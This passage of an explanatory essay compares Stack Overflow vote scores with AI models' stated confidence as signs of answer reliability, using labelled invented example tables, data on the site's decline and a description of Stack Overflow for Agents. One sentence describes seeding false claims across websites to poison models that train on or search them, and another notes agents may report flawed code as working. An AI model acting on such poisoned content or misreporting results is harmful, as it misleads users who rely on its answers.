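A fair test would put vote scores and stated confidence on the same scale. Researchers can convert a vote score of 12 into a probability by checking a large set of answers and finding what share of those with similar scores were right. They should do this with half of the checked answers and test the result on the other half, so that chance patterns don't make the scores look more reliable than they are.

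The invented example below extends the earlier one, in which 70 of 100 answers were right and a score above ten had a likelihood ratio of 2. A model that did not write the answers now rates all 100. For simplicity, the pattern is the same in both halves of the data.

| Signal | Answers | Right | Probability after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above ten | 68 | 56 | 82% |
| Score of ten or less | 32 | 14 | 44% |
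| Model states 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Model states 60% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The Brier score then gives a direct comparison, with lower figures better:

| Probability given to each answer | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 70% for every answer | 0.210 |
| From votes, after conversion | 0.178 |
| From the model, as stated | 0.206 |
| From the model, after conversion | 0.170 |
| From both, after conversion | 0.148 |

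The model's stated confidence does slightly better than the votes when both are corrected for everything that inflates them. Converted votes would look clearly better than the model's raw figures, because the conversion corrects the votes but leaves the model's overconfidence in place. Researchers should report both comparisons, because someone using a chatbot today sees only the raw figure.

The last row assumes that the two signals make independent errors, given whether the answer is right. An answer with a high score and high confidence is then right 89% of the time, and one with neither is right 12.5% of the time. The combination is more reliable than either signal alone, so the votes would still be useful even if the model's confidence were more reliable than they are. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because models are trained on many Stack Overflow pages and their confidence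 may partly repeat the voters' opinions.

Researchers could limit that problem by using questions posted after the model's training cutoff and waiting for votes to arrive. They would also need experts to check the answers without seeing the scores or the confidence figures.

None of the studies described so far compares community judgement with a model's stated confidence on the same questions. Fischer, Wang and colleagues compared votes with checked answers but did not ask a model for its confidence in those answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored models' confidence on private questions that no community had voted on.

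This test compares two signals on the same answers. A reader choosing between a web page and a chatbot also gets different answers, and the chatbot's may be right more often. Higher accuracy could improve the chatbot's Brier score and would be a good reason to use the chatbot, but it would not show that the chatbot's stated confidence can replace votes as a sign of reliability.

### Manipulation, speed, rare questions and auditing

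To inflate a score on Stack Overflow, someone needs several accounts with at least 15 reputation points each, which an account can earn from two upvotes on an answer. Downvoting requires 125 points. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of active users have enough points to upvote and 38% have enough to downvote.

Authors can also damage their own answers. After Stack Overflow announced its partnerships with OpenAI and Google, some contributors deleted or garbled their answers to protest the sale of their work. An edit does not remove earlier votes, so a ruined answer can keep a high score until someone restores the text. Scholtz and colleagues found that the number of edits reversed by moderators jumped around the time of the OpenAI announcement.

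Fake accounts on a voting site can't raise a model's confidence, but the model's developer can change the confidence of every answer at once, and may have a commercial reason to prefer a model that sounds sure. Someone who spreads a false claim across many websites could also make a model that trains on or searches those sites more likely to give the false answer and more confident in it.

A model's stated confidence is available within seconds, even for questions so rare that nobody would vote on an answer, while votes can take months. But testers have few checked answers on rare subjects, so stated confidence is least well tested where votes are scarcest. On an obscure question, two upvotes and a chatbot's "85%" may both be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

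Anyone can query Stack Overflow's public database, though it doesn't show who cast which vote. Outsiders can also test a model by asking it questions with known answers. But they usually can't inspect its training, and they have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

### The shrinking supply of votes and comments

The public database is also where the figures on Stack Overflow's decline come from. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, lists the number of new questions in selected months:

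| Month | New questions |
| --- | --- |
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Figures for single months change from one query to the next. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used an earlier query, which gave 1,442 questions for July 2026 and 1,076 for June. Cornelißen's later query gave 1,175 for July and 1,705 for June. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why July's figure fell but not why June's rose. Any plausible correction would still leave a steep decline, since the September figure is less than half a percent of the peak.

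The number of questions had almost halved by the time ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the decline. Many former users blame moderators who closed beginners' questions quickly and sometimes rudely. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that the fall since 2022 cannot all be attributed to AI, because moderators went on strike in 2023 and policies later changed. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) calls AI an accelerant, which seems fair and perhaps a little mild. The first halving took more than eight years, and the number then fell a further 84% in about two, even though complaints about moderation were not new.

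There is less evidence on votes, and it is older. In August 2023, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* described a chart in which votes fell along with questions and visits, based on data that Stack Overflow shares with its most active members. Engineers at Stack Overflow replied that they were not seeing such a dramatic drop. Because people now ask so few new questions, new answers must be collecting far fewer votes in total than in 2023, even if people still vote on old answers.

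Judgements may not get worse with fewer voters if the best ones stay. Under the jury theorem, one voter who is right 80% of the time is more reliable than a majority of eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the losses were mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors remained active and the remaining questions became harder. But Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports newer research that found experts leaving too.

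Some of the reassuring findings have also quickly become outdated. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. The whole site received fewer than 1,672 questions in September 2026.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Its senior vice-president of community argues in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. This holds for the archive, which is still online and in use. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, but 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI answer. The archive can't help much with software released this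 year, though, and its older answers will go out of date with fewer people around to add a warning.

Cornelißen writes that when a programmer solves a problem with an AI agent, a model that can run code and use other tools, the solution stays in that person's chat history. Five members of a team may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers, and none of them sees that a colleague's version failed.

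### Attaching human checks to AI answers

In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) launched a test version of a service meant to solve this problem, Stack Overflow for Agents. It works as follows:

1. A coding agent searches the service before it tries to solve a problem.
2. If it finds nothing and then solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. The service's instructions tell it to show the draft to the person it works for before publishing.
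3. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions.
4. These reports, together with votes and replies, build up beside the post.

Contributors earn reputation by testing other people's posts, not by writing their own. Each agent also belongs to a person's Stack Overflow account, so readers can hold somebody responsible. That account can have little reputation, however, and the one in the announcement's example has only 101 points. InfoQ's *Stack Overflow for Agents* (2026) describes cq, a similar open-source project from Mozilla.

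Unlike a chat window, the design keeps the answer in one place, where later users can add conditions and corrections. A report that a solution ran on a certain version is also more informative than an upvote. But ten agents that run on the same model may all overlook the same flaw. Any of them will notice if the code crashes, but all ten may report success, as human voters did, if it runs without errors yet accepts every security certificate.

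The service also needs people willing to review and test, and many of those people are angry with the company. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) reports that the launch announcement stood at minus 48 votes on the community's discussion site. Scholtz and colleagues give scores of minus 459 for the Google partnership announcement and minus 1,065 for the OpenAI one.

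A simpler combination would attach an expert's endorsement to a stored AI answer. The endorsement would show who checked the answer, when, with which version of the software, and whether they ran the code or only read it. If the model later rewrote the answer, the endorsement would have to lapse, because the expert had approved different text.

Experts' time is limited, so the model's confidence could help them decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues propose that AI agents similarly use their own uncertainty to decide when to look something up. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 20 errors, an expert who checked the 12 answers at 50% confidence would find eight errors, compared with two or three if they checked 12 answers at random.

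Under that system, the expert would never check the 12 confident errors. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the 88 answers given at 95%. A sample of 22 would contain about three of the errors. It would also give a rough estimate of how often answers given at 95% are correct, which the expert could publish and update after checking more answers.
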